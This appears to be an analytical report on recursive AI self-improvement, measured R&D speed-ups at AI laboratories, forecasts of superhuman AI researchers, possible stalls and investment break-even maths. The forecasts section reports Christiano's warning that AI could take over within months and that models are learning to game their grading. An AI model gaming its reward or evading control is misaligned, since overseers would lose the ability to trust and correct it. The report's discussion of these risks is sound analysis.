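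The time that feedback takes matters more. A differential equation treats feedback as continuous, but a developer has to design, train and test a model before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the length of this loop the generation time. Suppose that A starts at 1 and grows at a rate of A² per year. With continuous feedback, A becomes infinite after one year. With feedback in yearly rounds, A goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806, and passes 3 million in the fifth year, but it never becomes infinite.

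AI capability can reach infinity at a finite date only if the rounds of improvement shorten fast enough that their total length is finite. Rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 years and so on meet this condition because they never add up to more than two years, whereas the sum of rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 years and so on has no limit. Ord proves that if the rounds meet this condition, the size of the gain in each round hardly matters. Even shrinking gains produce a singularity, provided that the sum of the gains has no limit.

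The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described such a case in 1985. If AI researchers did all the work of making computers faster, each doubling of computer speed would also double the researchers' speed. The first doubling might take two years, the next one year, then six months, and so on, with speed reaching infinity after four years. But if no doubling could take less than a month, the first five would take 46.5 months, and growth would then be exponential, with computer speed doubling every month, or increasing 4,096-fold a year.

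Ord thinks each round of improvement probably has a minimum length. Rewriting the software tools around a model can take seconds, but those tools are only a small part of what makes AI good at research. Improving pre-training takes months, and replacing the technology that prints the most advanced chips takes decades. AI progress might therefore accelerate while the rounds get shorter, then grow exponentially at a faster rate than before once the rounds stop getting shorter, and finally level off.

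This makes an explosion hard to recognise from data. Growth of 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third is faster than exponential, but if the pattern continued, A would grow as e^(0.05t²), which is finite at every time t. Ord argues that measurements over a limited period cannot confirm or rule out a singularity unless researchers also assume the form of the equation. The length of each round would be useful evidence, and Ord suggests requiring developers to report it. Whether growth reaches a singularity matters less for safety, because a constant tenfold speed-up would already produce a decade of progress each year.

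### Capability and efficiency

Ord's analysis leaves open whether the returns to AI research are high enough for it to accelerate at all. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) estimates those returns from recent data. In the Jones model, researchers are interchangeable, so enough first-year students could outperform the best AI researcher alive. Tadepalli instead divides research into tasks and defines capability as the share of tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency as the amount of research that each unit of compute produces on those tasks. Compute here means only the chips that run AI systems doing research.

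When A rises by 1%, efficiency rises by η% and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by μ%. A further number, σ, measures how well extra work on one task makes up for too little on another. It lies between 0 and 1, and at 0 extra work elsewhere doesn't help at all. With λ and β as in the Jones model, a software intelligence explosion requires both

λη > β (efficiency)

λμ > (1 − σ)β (capability)

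Greater efficiency alone doesn't produce explosive growth, because the tasks left to people limit total output. Economists call this the Baumol effect. If AI can do a share α of research tasks, L human researchers with unlimited AI help can do at most as much as L/(1 − α)^(1/(1−σ)) researchers working alone, where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. At Tadepalli's central value of σ = 0.61, the maximum is about 6 times what the people could do alone if AI can do half the tasks, and about 370 times if it can do 90%.

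Teaching AI to do more tasks is not enough to produce explosive growth if the amount of compute stays the same, because that compute has to be spread across more tasks. If the chips do the work of 1,000 researchers and the laboratory employs another 1,000, the total cannot exceed the work of 2,000, however many tasks AI learns to do.

The level of technology has no natural unit, so Tadepalli rewrites the conditions as ratios of observable growth rates. Both ratios must be greater than 1:

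efficiency returns = g_ν / g_R = 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

capability returns = (k · s · g_h) / ((1 − σ) · g_R) = 3.45

The growth rates are continuous and yearly. Efficiency (g_ν) grew at 0.92, or about 2.5-fold a year, and research staff (g_R) at 0.86, or about 2.4-fold. The time horizon (g_h) grew at 1.93, doubling every 131 days. Tadepalli attributes 46% (s) of that growth to software and the rest to more compute. The value of k, 1.31, comes from the lengths of METR's tasks and implies that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work people still do.

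The central estimates meet both conditions, but the 95% intervals are wide, at 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and 0.60 to 8.22 for capability. Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of inputs from their plausible ranges, and 49% of them led to an explosion. Efficiency alone was too slow in 37%, capability alone in 7%, and both in the remaining 7%. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as a probability, because the data are noisy and come from the past.

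A firmer result is that efficiency is probably the bottleneck, since it had the lower return in 80% of the draws. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth produced an explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest growth. Estimates of this growth rate are poor. Tadepalli's main source puts it at 3.2-fold a year, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 6.8. Using the ends of that interval, with nothing else changed, would give efficiency returns of 0.5 or 2.2. The faster doubling of time horizons in 2026 makes little difference, because it strengthens a condition that the central estimate already meets comfortably.

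The model leaves out the compute that developers need to train new AI models and run experiments, which could make an explosion harder than the model implies. It also counts AI that chooses research directions better than any person only as a gain in efficiency, and it assumes that some tasks always remain for people. These two simplifications could make an explosion easier than the model implies. The data also cover different periods, with staff growth measured mostly since late 2022 and the main efficiency estimate covering only April 2024 to November 2025.

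### Weak links and scarce compute

In a 2026 working paper, *Past automation and future A.I.: How weak links tame the growth explosion*, Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti develop the Baumol effect into a wider objection. They argue that output is limited by its slowest essential step, the "weak link". If AI writes code instantly but people still need a week to decide what to test, faster coding soon stops helping.

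Tadepalli's model has a similar structure, so it can be used to estimate how strong the weak links would have to be to bring capability returns below 1. If extra work on one task could never make up for too little on another, σ would be zero and capability returns would fall from 3.45 to about 1.35, still above 1. They would fall below 1 if research also contained many more long tasks than METR's set. With σ at zero and k at 0.52, the bottom of Tadepalli's range, they would be about 0.5.

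AI might also never be able to do some tasks, however long the horizon became. If it could never do 5% of research, total research could reach at most 20 times the human-only level with σ at zero, but roughly 2,200 times with σ at 0.61. These weak links would eventually stop the acceleration in both cases, though with the higher σ only after research had increased enormously.

The model's treatment of task length is probably its weakest point here. It assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none longer, but real AI systems fail at some short tasks and succeed at some long ones. A single type of short task that AI consistently failed at could become a weak link.

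Compute could be a weak link too. AI researchers can propose more experiments, but each one needs chips. With ten times as many researchers and the same chips, each researcher gets a tenth of the experimental compute. How much this slows progress depends on how well careful thought or smaller experiments can replace large ones. Tadepalli reports that estimates range from no substitution to easy substitution, which is too wide to decide the question.

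*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, a 2026 National Bureau of Economic Research paper by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, models two feedback loops. In the first, research in one sector makes research in others more productive, as when better software helps to design better chips. In the second, higher output pays for more research. In the model, growth becomes explosive if the two loops together overcome the rising difficulty of finding ideas.

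In a simple simulation by Davidson and colleagues, fully automating software research and automating 5% of research in other sectors led to a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks did not change this if automation advanced fast enough. The result weakens the claim that a fixed supply of chips would stop an explosion, because the supply could grow. But the simulation assumes complete automation of software research, which no laboratory has achieved. Ord's point about time also applies, because feedback loops that depend on chip factories are slow.

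### What the laboratories have measured

The most direct evidence on whether AI speeds up AI development comes from inside the laboratories, where people's impressions can be misleading. In a 2025 METR trial, 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks, some with AI tools and some without. They believed AI had made them 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower, according to the abstract quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. The tools were much weaker than those of 2026, but the trial is still a reason to distrust self-reports.

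In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its Mythos model made staff about four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* took this to mean that AI was as useful as having every employee work four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking, and considered that very unlikely. In May, METR criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions.

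By the second quarter, engineers were producing eight times as many lines of code a day, though Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Tom's Hardware reports gains on two measures closer to research itself. Claude succeeded at 76% of the hardest and vaguest coding tasks in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. In a test of speeding up AI training code, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. In August, however, Anthropic still did not believe that AI had doubled the speed of its research, according to Benzinga (2026).

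METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on November 5, after its researchers had spent 11 weeks examining internal data and had interviewed about 15 key staff. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the main results at length. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's own index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR estimated a twofold speed-up on well-specified tasks only, and would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

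METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR very tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. The index may exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. The estimate also relies on unreleased models. An earlier figure from Anthropic, which excluded the newest of these models, was 1.7.

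Staff who used the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence. Even if the staff were right, the overall speed-up could be much smaller. If AI made 45% of the work 12 times as fast and the rest no faster, the rest would limit the overall speed-up to 1.7 times (1/(0.55 + 0.45/12) = 1.70).

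METR found no major bottleneck likely to stop further progress in the next 12 months, whether in algorithms, data, training compute or compute for experiments. This is the best available evidence against the compute objection, but METR had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times and was not confident. Anthropic's redactions also cover the analysis of bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, said in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. McCandlish also noted METR's conclusion that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

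A twofold speed-up shows that the feedback exists, but an explosion requires the speed-up to keep growing. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR thinks Anthropic's public risk report in August understated the acceleration. This makes it harder to tell how much of the apparent jump between August and November was new.

### The forecasts of November 2026

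METR's report led several forecasters to change their predicted dates within days. The AI Futures Project, a research group known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, made the most detailed revision. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

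They estimate from METR's findings that AI has made progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast. In August, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November. They used several methods to work out what would follow:

| Method | When a superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's ability to choose good research, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
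| Extend the exponential growth in the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in speed-up for each point gained on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Run the group's own model, keeping only the runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

Most of these methods depend on data from the same company, so their close agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The group's own model gives later dates when it also has to match a smaller speed-up of 1.2 in May. Lifland and colleagues could not find out why the model had been wrong.

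Their forecasts have also moved both ways. At the end of 2025 the group delayed its date for superintelligence by about three years, to 2034, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. A few months later, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved one member's date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made only a slight further change. One would expect changes of this size if progress is near the boundary between fading and accelerating feedback, where small differences in the data lead to very different futures.

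Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, also predicted very rapid progress and called for a pause. Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* reports Christiano's view that AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. In a lecture reported by Forbes Australia, Christiano said the risk was high over the next three years because training rewards models for high scores and they are learning to game the grading. That argument is mainly about losing control of AI, so it adds little independent evidence about the speed of progress.

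Sentinel, a forecasting group, moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to Nextgov/FCW. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and warns against treating the possibility as the expected outcome.

### Capability and economic output

A superhuman AI researcher would not immediately make the economy grow explosively. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* says that would happen only if each dollar the economy spends on running AI eventually returns more than a dollar of output. A software intelligence explosion could happen inside existing data centres, but economic output also depends on machines, energy, buildings and people.

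The weak-links argument is therefore stronger for the economy than for AI research. Suppose that AI took over, at almost no cost, tasks that fill 30% of all working hours, and that the economy needed every kind of task in fixed proportions. Moving the freed workers to the remaining tasks would raise output by about 43%, because 1/0.7 = 1.43. That gain would be huge but would happen only once. Growth would keep accelerating only if AI and robots continued to take over the remaining work, including construction, transport and care.

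Output could also accelerate without a software intelligence explosion. In the model of Davidson and colleagues, higher output funds more research. Forethought gives an 80% chance to the chip-production loop, which works mainly through physical expansion. Factories and power stations take years to build, so if both explosions happened, the one in output would probably come after the one in software.

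## What a stall would be, and the evidence for and against one

A stall would be a period of years in which more research and compute bring little improvement in AI models, whatever happens to prices, sales or profits. On an explosive or logarithmic path, they would keep producing better models. Critics have announced a stall more than once since 2022, often because a chart had flattened for some other reason.

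### Flat charts without a stall

Yearly gains on a test shrink once models can answer most of its questions. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, compares spending on AI research, which rose from $52 billion a year to a projected $250 billion in 2025, with yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. The gains fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, and El Louadi concludes that returns are diminishing. But a model that already scores 90% can gain at most 10 more points, however much it improves. Scores on harder tests rose quickly in 2025. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, report that the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from over 100 fields, rose from about 5% to 25% between January and October of that year.

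Progress can also pause while developers move from one method to another. GPT-4 came 33 months after GPT-3 (Booth 2024, *Has AI Progress Really Slowed Down?*). In 2025 OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* explains that OpenAI focused on post-training, the stages after pre-training, and that pressure from competitors left too little time for the necessary testing on a larger model. A chart of training compute would therefore show a fall between the two models, even though time horizons kept rising.

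Developers may also slow down on purpose. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary slowdown in 2026, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, according to The Indian Express. If developers didn't release their best models, charts of public models would flatten while the technology kept improving. Anthropic's acceleration is already hard to see for a similar reason. Mowshowitz notes that its public models alone could look like a single jump with no change in the underlying pace, and that the faster pace is clear only when unreleased models are included.

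### The S-curve

The usual picture of a stall is an S-curve, or logistic curve, in which growth starts out exponential, slows as it nears a ceiling and then stops. Suppose that a quantity x starts at 1 and would double in every period if it had no ceiling. With a ceiling K, it follows

x(t) = K · 2^t / (K + 2^t − 1)

While 2^t is small compared with K, x is almost exactly 2^t, so the ceiling hardly matters. The table applies this to a time horizon that starts at one hour, with ceilings of 1,000 hours (about half a working year) and 10,000 hours (about five working years).

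| Periods elapsed | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1,000 hours | Ceiling of 10,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 16 | 15.8 | 16.0 |
| 6 | 64 | 60 | 64 |
| 8 | 256 | 204 | 250 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 929 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 804 | 2,906 |

After four periods the curves differ by less than 2%. METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, and measurements that imprecise could not distinguish the curves. After eight periods the lower S-curve is still only 20% below the exponential. The gap reaches a factor of two after ten periods, when the horizon on the lower S-curve is halfway to its ceiling. The slowdown is visible slightly earlier in the growth rate, because between periods 8 and 10 the exponential quadruples while the lower S-curve grows only 2.5-fold.

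METR does not fit an S-curve to its data because it has seen no slowdown, and without one, small differences in the data lead to very different ceilings. The steady growth so far is therefore weak evidence against a ceiling a few years away. Progress may also consist of several S-curves, one for each method, which together stay close to an exponential as long as new methods keep arriving. To predict when growth will end, a forecaster needs an argument about what would end it.

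### What could cause a stall

The most discussed explanation in 2024 was a shortage of data. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, suggested to Booth that there was not enough fresh data left. Sasha Luccioni of the AI company Hugging Face thought that models could learn only so much from text and images, and Ege Erdil of Epoch AI said that good data was especially scarce in mathematics and reasoning. But AI has since made some of its most impressive progress in mathematics. Reinforcement learning doesn't require more human writing, though it does need problems whose answers software can check.

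That reply is weaker where nobody can check the answer automatically. In METR's November 2026 tests, models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's researchers considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing a research direction is similar, because it takes a long time to confirm that the choice was successful. A stall in judgement alone is therefore easier to imagine than a general one, and it could still hold back AI research.

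Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks the limit lies in language models themselves. Landymore, in *Experts Concerned That AI Progress Could Be Speeding Toward a Sudden Wall*, summarises LeCun's alternative, a "world model" that learns from physical data instead of only from language. It would predict how actions would change a situation, so a machine could compare plans before trying them. David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, has a similar worry about transformers, the neural-network design behind today's chatbots. Bader told Milmo in *We could hit a wall* that if human-level AI needs a different design, building ever larger transformers is like building taller ladders to reach the moon.

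One measurement gives this view some support. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested models on 43 benchmarks without letting them write out their reasoning. It found that GPT-5.5 then succeeds half the time on questions that take people about three minutes, and that this time horizon has doubled only about once a year since 2019. Much of the faster growth on METR's tasks must therefore come from models working through many steps.

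But developers have no reason to impose such a restriction. Their models reason at length, run code and check the results, and the combination keeps improving. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus credits many of the recent gains to tools such as code interpreters, and says they vindicate systems that combine neural networks with explicit rules. Even if he is right, capability has still risen. A limit on transformers would cause only a pause if another design were ready to replace them, which depends partly on whether anyone has paid to develop one.

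Marcus's other main objection is that models are unreliable. METR's best-known figures are for tasks that a model completes only half the time, a success rate far too low for most jobs. METR answers that its 80% horizons are shorter but follow a very similar trend, and it expects the same at higher levels of reliability. It has not measured a 99% horizon, because that would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

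Progress could also stop for lack of money or electricity. Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, told Booth in 2024 that training a model with 100 times the compute of GPT-4 would take up to a million chips, more than any known cluster had. The technology analyst Benedict Evans told Milmo in January 2026 that the spending was large but not impossible, since oil and gas extraction costs about $600 billion a year. The four largest builders now plan to spend more than that in 2026. A stronger reason to doubt a stall is that algorithms would keep improving if spending stopped growing, so progress would slow without ending. The greater danger is that a technical pause could scare off the investors whose money developers need to get past it.

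Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks, told Milmo that there is a "clear possibility" of hitting a wall, meaning some unforeseen difficulty that nobody solves quickly. But he called this unlikely and expects progress to continue. In October 2025, he and colleagues had argued that the year's improvements came largely without bigger training runs, which suggested that researchers had more clever techniques to discover. This is a fair argument against an imminent stall, though the success of one technique is weak evidence of how many remain.

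### The wall of 2024

The best-known prediction of a wall dates from November 2024. The Information reported that Orion, an unreleased OpenAI model, had fallen short of expectations in internal tests. Reuters and Bloomberg then reported that leading developers were getting diminishing returns from larger models. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, said that the gains from bigger models had plateaued, and Marcus told Booth, "Now it seems like we are stuck." Altman replied on social media that "there is no wall." All three men had something at stake. Sutskever's new company had less compute than its rivals, and Altman's company needed investors to believe that progress would continue.

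Insiders had observed that larger pre-training runs were improving models less than they had hoped. After talking to people at OpenAI and Anthropic, Sevilla thought their hopes had been extremely high, with some expecting a model that could write a doctoral thesis. Marcus inferred that the whole approach was near its limit, but OpenAI had already released a preview of o1, which improved its answers by reasoning for longer. Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning then drove most of the progress of 2025. The best score on GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions, rose from about 75% to 85%, and the time horizon roughly tripled between January and August.

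Doubts returned that summer when GPT-5 scored only slightly better than its predecessor on benchmarks, and faded in November after Google released Gemini 3, according to Landymore. Early in 2026, *METR time horizons now 10x/year* predicted that growth in time horizons would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a large share of compute. Growth could still slow in 2027, but in November 2026 the horizon was still doubling every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. Forecasts have also been too low. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a forecast that the horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, with only about a one-in-five chance of exceeding 40. A model released in February reached about 12 hours, and GPT-6 Astra has since reached roughly 40.

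The most striking evidence that AI had not stalled comes from mathematics in 2026. Rodriguez notes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that AI helped to settle a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for 87 years. In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. They wrote the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Anthropic also proved that VP is not equal to VNP, an algebraic relative of the still-open P versus NP problem.

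These proofs are less useful for measuring the pace of progress. A problem is either solved or unsolved, so steady improvement can produce no results for years and then several at once. AI also does best in fields like mathematics, where answers can be checked automatically, so we can infer little from the proofs about work that requires judgement.

### OpenAI's base models

Figures in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, help to explain what happened in 2024. The paper reports how well the company's base models (models that have finished pre-training but not the later stages) predict text from OpenAI's internal codebase that was not in their training data. The measure, log-perplexity, is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. It is the same kind of prediction error as the test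 loss in the scaling laws, and lower is better.

The last column below converts each figure back into a typical probability, e^(−log-perplexity), assuming natural logarithms.

| Base model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that began solving open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range in which Pachocki expects further new abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

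Models went from fluent conversation to new mathematics while their score rose only from 37% to 47%. A small rise can have a large effect because each answer consists of thousands of tokens, and later training and longer reasoning also helped. Pachocki acknowledges that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which score.

Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* notes the long flat stretch in the middle of OpenAI's chart, where GPT-5.2 predicted text little better than GPT-4 had almost three years earlier. Steep improvement began only with GPT-5.3. The 2024 reports were therefore largely right about pre-training at OpenAI, but the company's models kept improving through reinforcement learning and reasoning. OpenAI attributes the 2026 acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and partly to automation.

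The flat stretch may be partly an artefact of measurement. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and longer tokens are harder to predict, so a better model could get the same score. Ord also suspects that the shape of the curve comes from how OpenAI measured it, though Mowshowitz doubts this. Comparing scores between companies is even harder. Microsoft's MAI-2 score of 0.819 is comparable only because Microsoft used OpenAI's test data and the same tokens. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, researchers at Google DeepMind object that a low score does not prove a model is accurate.

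Perplexity also has a floor, because no model can predict text perfectly, but its level is unknown. The fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would have removed about half of the avoidable error if the floor were 0.60, but only a quarter if it were 0.30. The curve has to flatten near the floor, but Pachocki expects smaller gains there to bring larger leaps in ability. A flat perplexity curve would therefore not be enough to establish a stall.

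### Time horizons and their critics

METR's time horizons do include reasoning and later training. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated a doubling time of about 196 days for the whole period since 2019 and 131 days since 2023. The latest figure is 3.6 months, or about 110 days. By these estimates, growth has sped up rather than stalled.

The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons are. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks and for people who failed them. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, and ErnestScribbler could not test whether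 it had. *WeirdML Time Horizons* found a doubling time of roughly five months on a different benchmark, although a language model had estimated the human times.

Equal steps on METR's chart are not equally difficult for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty hardly increases between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The chart probably overstates the progress from GPT-4, at 4 minutes, to o1, at 40. The growth from 40 minutes to a working week lies outside the easy range, so this effect cannot explain it.

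In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR timed a small, unrepresentative group of people and that the tasks are unrealistic. For example, the models don't have to work with anyone else, and mistakes seldom have serious consequences. These are good reasons not to draw conclusions about jobs directly from a time horizon, but weaker reasons to doubt that the models are improving, unless the improvement is limited to tasks of this kind.

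### Why one history has two shapes

Epoch AI's capability index usually rises in something close to a straight line, while METR's horizons shoot upwards. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that the two charts are essentially the same picture with different vertical scales. The index combines about 50 benchmarks and 200 models by fitting

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α sets how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. METR's formula for the chance of completing a task, 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), can take the same form:

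p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

The logarithm of the time horizon, ln h, now replaces capability, and the logarithm of the task's length replaces difficulty. When capability measured this way rises steadily, the horizon in hours grows exponentially. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* equates five points on Epoch AI's index with about one doubling of the 80% horizon. Four gains of five points each would therefore lengthen a 1-hour horizon to about 2, 4, 8 and then 16 hours.

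METR estimated 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 for Opus 4.6. If these times measured progress directly, the 426-minute gain between the two versions would exceed all earlier progress in AI, which is an odd conclusion. Lewis suggests that people need exponentially more time as tasks get harder, so the curve may reflect human working time as much as AI progress. But a straight line on the index does not prove steady progress either, because the index's units also depend on the formula.

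Another weakness of the index is that researchers write new benchmarks to suit the models of the day. The index began rising faster in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, but many new tests of coding, mathematics and multi-step reasoning appeared at the same time. Reasoning models were good at these tests, which may explain part of the speed-up. If new tests separated models over ever narrower ranges of ability, the index could also hide a stall by continuing to rise after real progress had slowed. Correcting for this statistically requires assuming that every benchmark has a score curve of the same shape.

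Anthropic's version of the index, which has risen almost twice as fast since October 2025, shares these weaknesses. METR attributes the faster rise mostly to AI-assisted research, while the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whom Naam cites, think faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of it. Under either explanation, a stall at Anthropic seems unlikely.

### Best performance and consistent performance

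A model's best results can keep improving while it remains unreliable. METR runs each model six times on every task, and on about a third of the tasks near its horizon, GPT-5 succeeded in some runs and failed in others. This supports Marcus's objection about reliability. METR also found that performance drops substantially when it judges the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scoring.

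AI can do much worse on real work inside AI companies than benchmarks suggest. Naam estimates that its time horizon, the length of real tasks on which it succeeds 80% of the time, is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The horizons predicted from Epoch AI's index are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap arises because the companies measure task length by how long an expert who knows the project would take, and such an expert can be up to ten times as fast as the people METR timed. Naam also finds that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict.

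This is probably the best current evidence that benchmarks exaggerate the pace of useful progress, but OpenAI's agents have still improved. OpenAI reports that their success rate on research tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% in March to 35% in October. Results also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

### What would count as a stall

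A complete halt would look flat on every scale, but a slowdown is harder to define because it can appear on one scale and not another. If a horizon grew from 40 hours to 80 in one year and to 120 in the next, it would gain 40 hours each year, but its growth would slow from one doubling a year to about 0.6. Forecasters therefore need to choose a measure and a threshold in advance.

A reasonable threshold for a stall is a doubling time above 14 months, twice METR's original estimate, for at least two years. A shorter slowdown could be an ordinary gap between methods, and a single disappointing release would be even weaker evidence. Mowshowitz, for example, found GPT-6.2 Astra more intelligent than its predecessors but less useful in several ways. The other observations in the table help rule out other explanations.

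| Observation | Explanation it would help to rule out | Situation in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| METR's horizon takes more than 14 months to double for at least two years, on a test that still includes tasks the best models fail | A saturated test or one weak release | Doubling in about 3.6 months |
| Base models and later training both stop bringing gains | A pause between methods | OpenAI's base models improving steeply |
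| Unreleased models are no better than public ones | A deliberate slowdown | Anthropic's unreleased models are better |
| Consistency and success on real work stop rising | Continued gains in reliability that harder tests miss | OpenAI's agents improving, but more slowly than benchmark trends imply |

Outsiders cannot make the third observation without the kind of access that Anthropic gave METR. They would also need to know whether compute was still growing. If capability stopped rising while compute kept multiplying, the methods would be the limit. If both stopped together, the cause could be a lack of money or power, and progress might resume once developers could build again.

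## How capable AI could still fail to repay its investors

Investors can lose money on AI even if progress never stalls. Chips and data centres age, so their owners have only a few years to recover what they paid and earn a return. A better model helps only if customers spend enough on it and enough of that money reaches those owners.

### The break-even calculation

Suppose that equipment costs P and lasts n years, and that investors require a return of r a year. As with a mortgage, the equal yearly payment that repays them is

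payment = P · r / (1 − (1 + r)^(−n))

To earn a 10% return on $1 trillion of equipment that lasts five years, investors need to receive about $264 billion a year. If half of revenue is left after electricity, staff and other running costs, customers have to pay about $528 billion a year. The table varies the life of the equipment and the share of revenue left.

| Life of equipment | Yearly payment | Revenue needed if 70% is left | If 50% is left | If 30% is left |
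|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $402 billion | $574 billion | $804 billion | $1,340 billion |
| 5 years | $264 billion | $377 billion | $528 billion | $879 billion |
| 8 years | $187 billion | $268 billion | $375 billion | $625 billion |

A margin of 50% is a plausible middle case. Anthropic took in $1.70 for every dollar it spent on compute in the third quarter of 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO*. So about 59 cents of each dollar of revenue went to its compute suppliers, which have their own running costs. Margins also don't widen automatically with sales, as they do for ordinary software. OpenAI's need for computing power has grown closely in step with its revenue, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI faces a make-or-break year in 2026*.

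Buildings and power supplies last longer than chips, which somewhat reduces the revenue needed to repay the investment. Goldman Sachs assumes a price of $80,500 for one of Nvidia's Rubin processors with its share of the server, $15 million per megawatt of data centre and $2,500 per kilowatt of new power. A processor that needs 3.6 kilowatts, including cooling, would require a further $54,000 of building and $9,000 of power supply, so the chips make up about 56% of the total. If they last 5 years and the rest lasts 20, the payment on $1 trillion falls to about $200 billion a year and the required revenue to about $400 billion.

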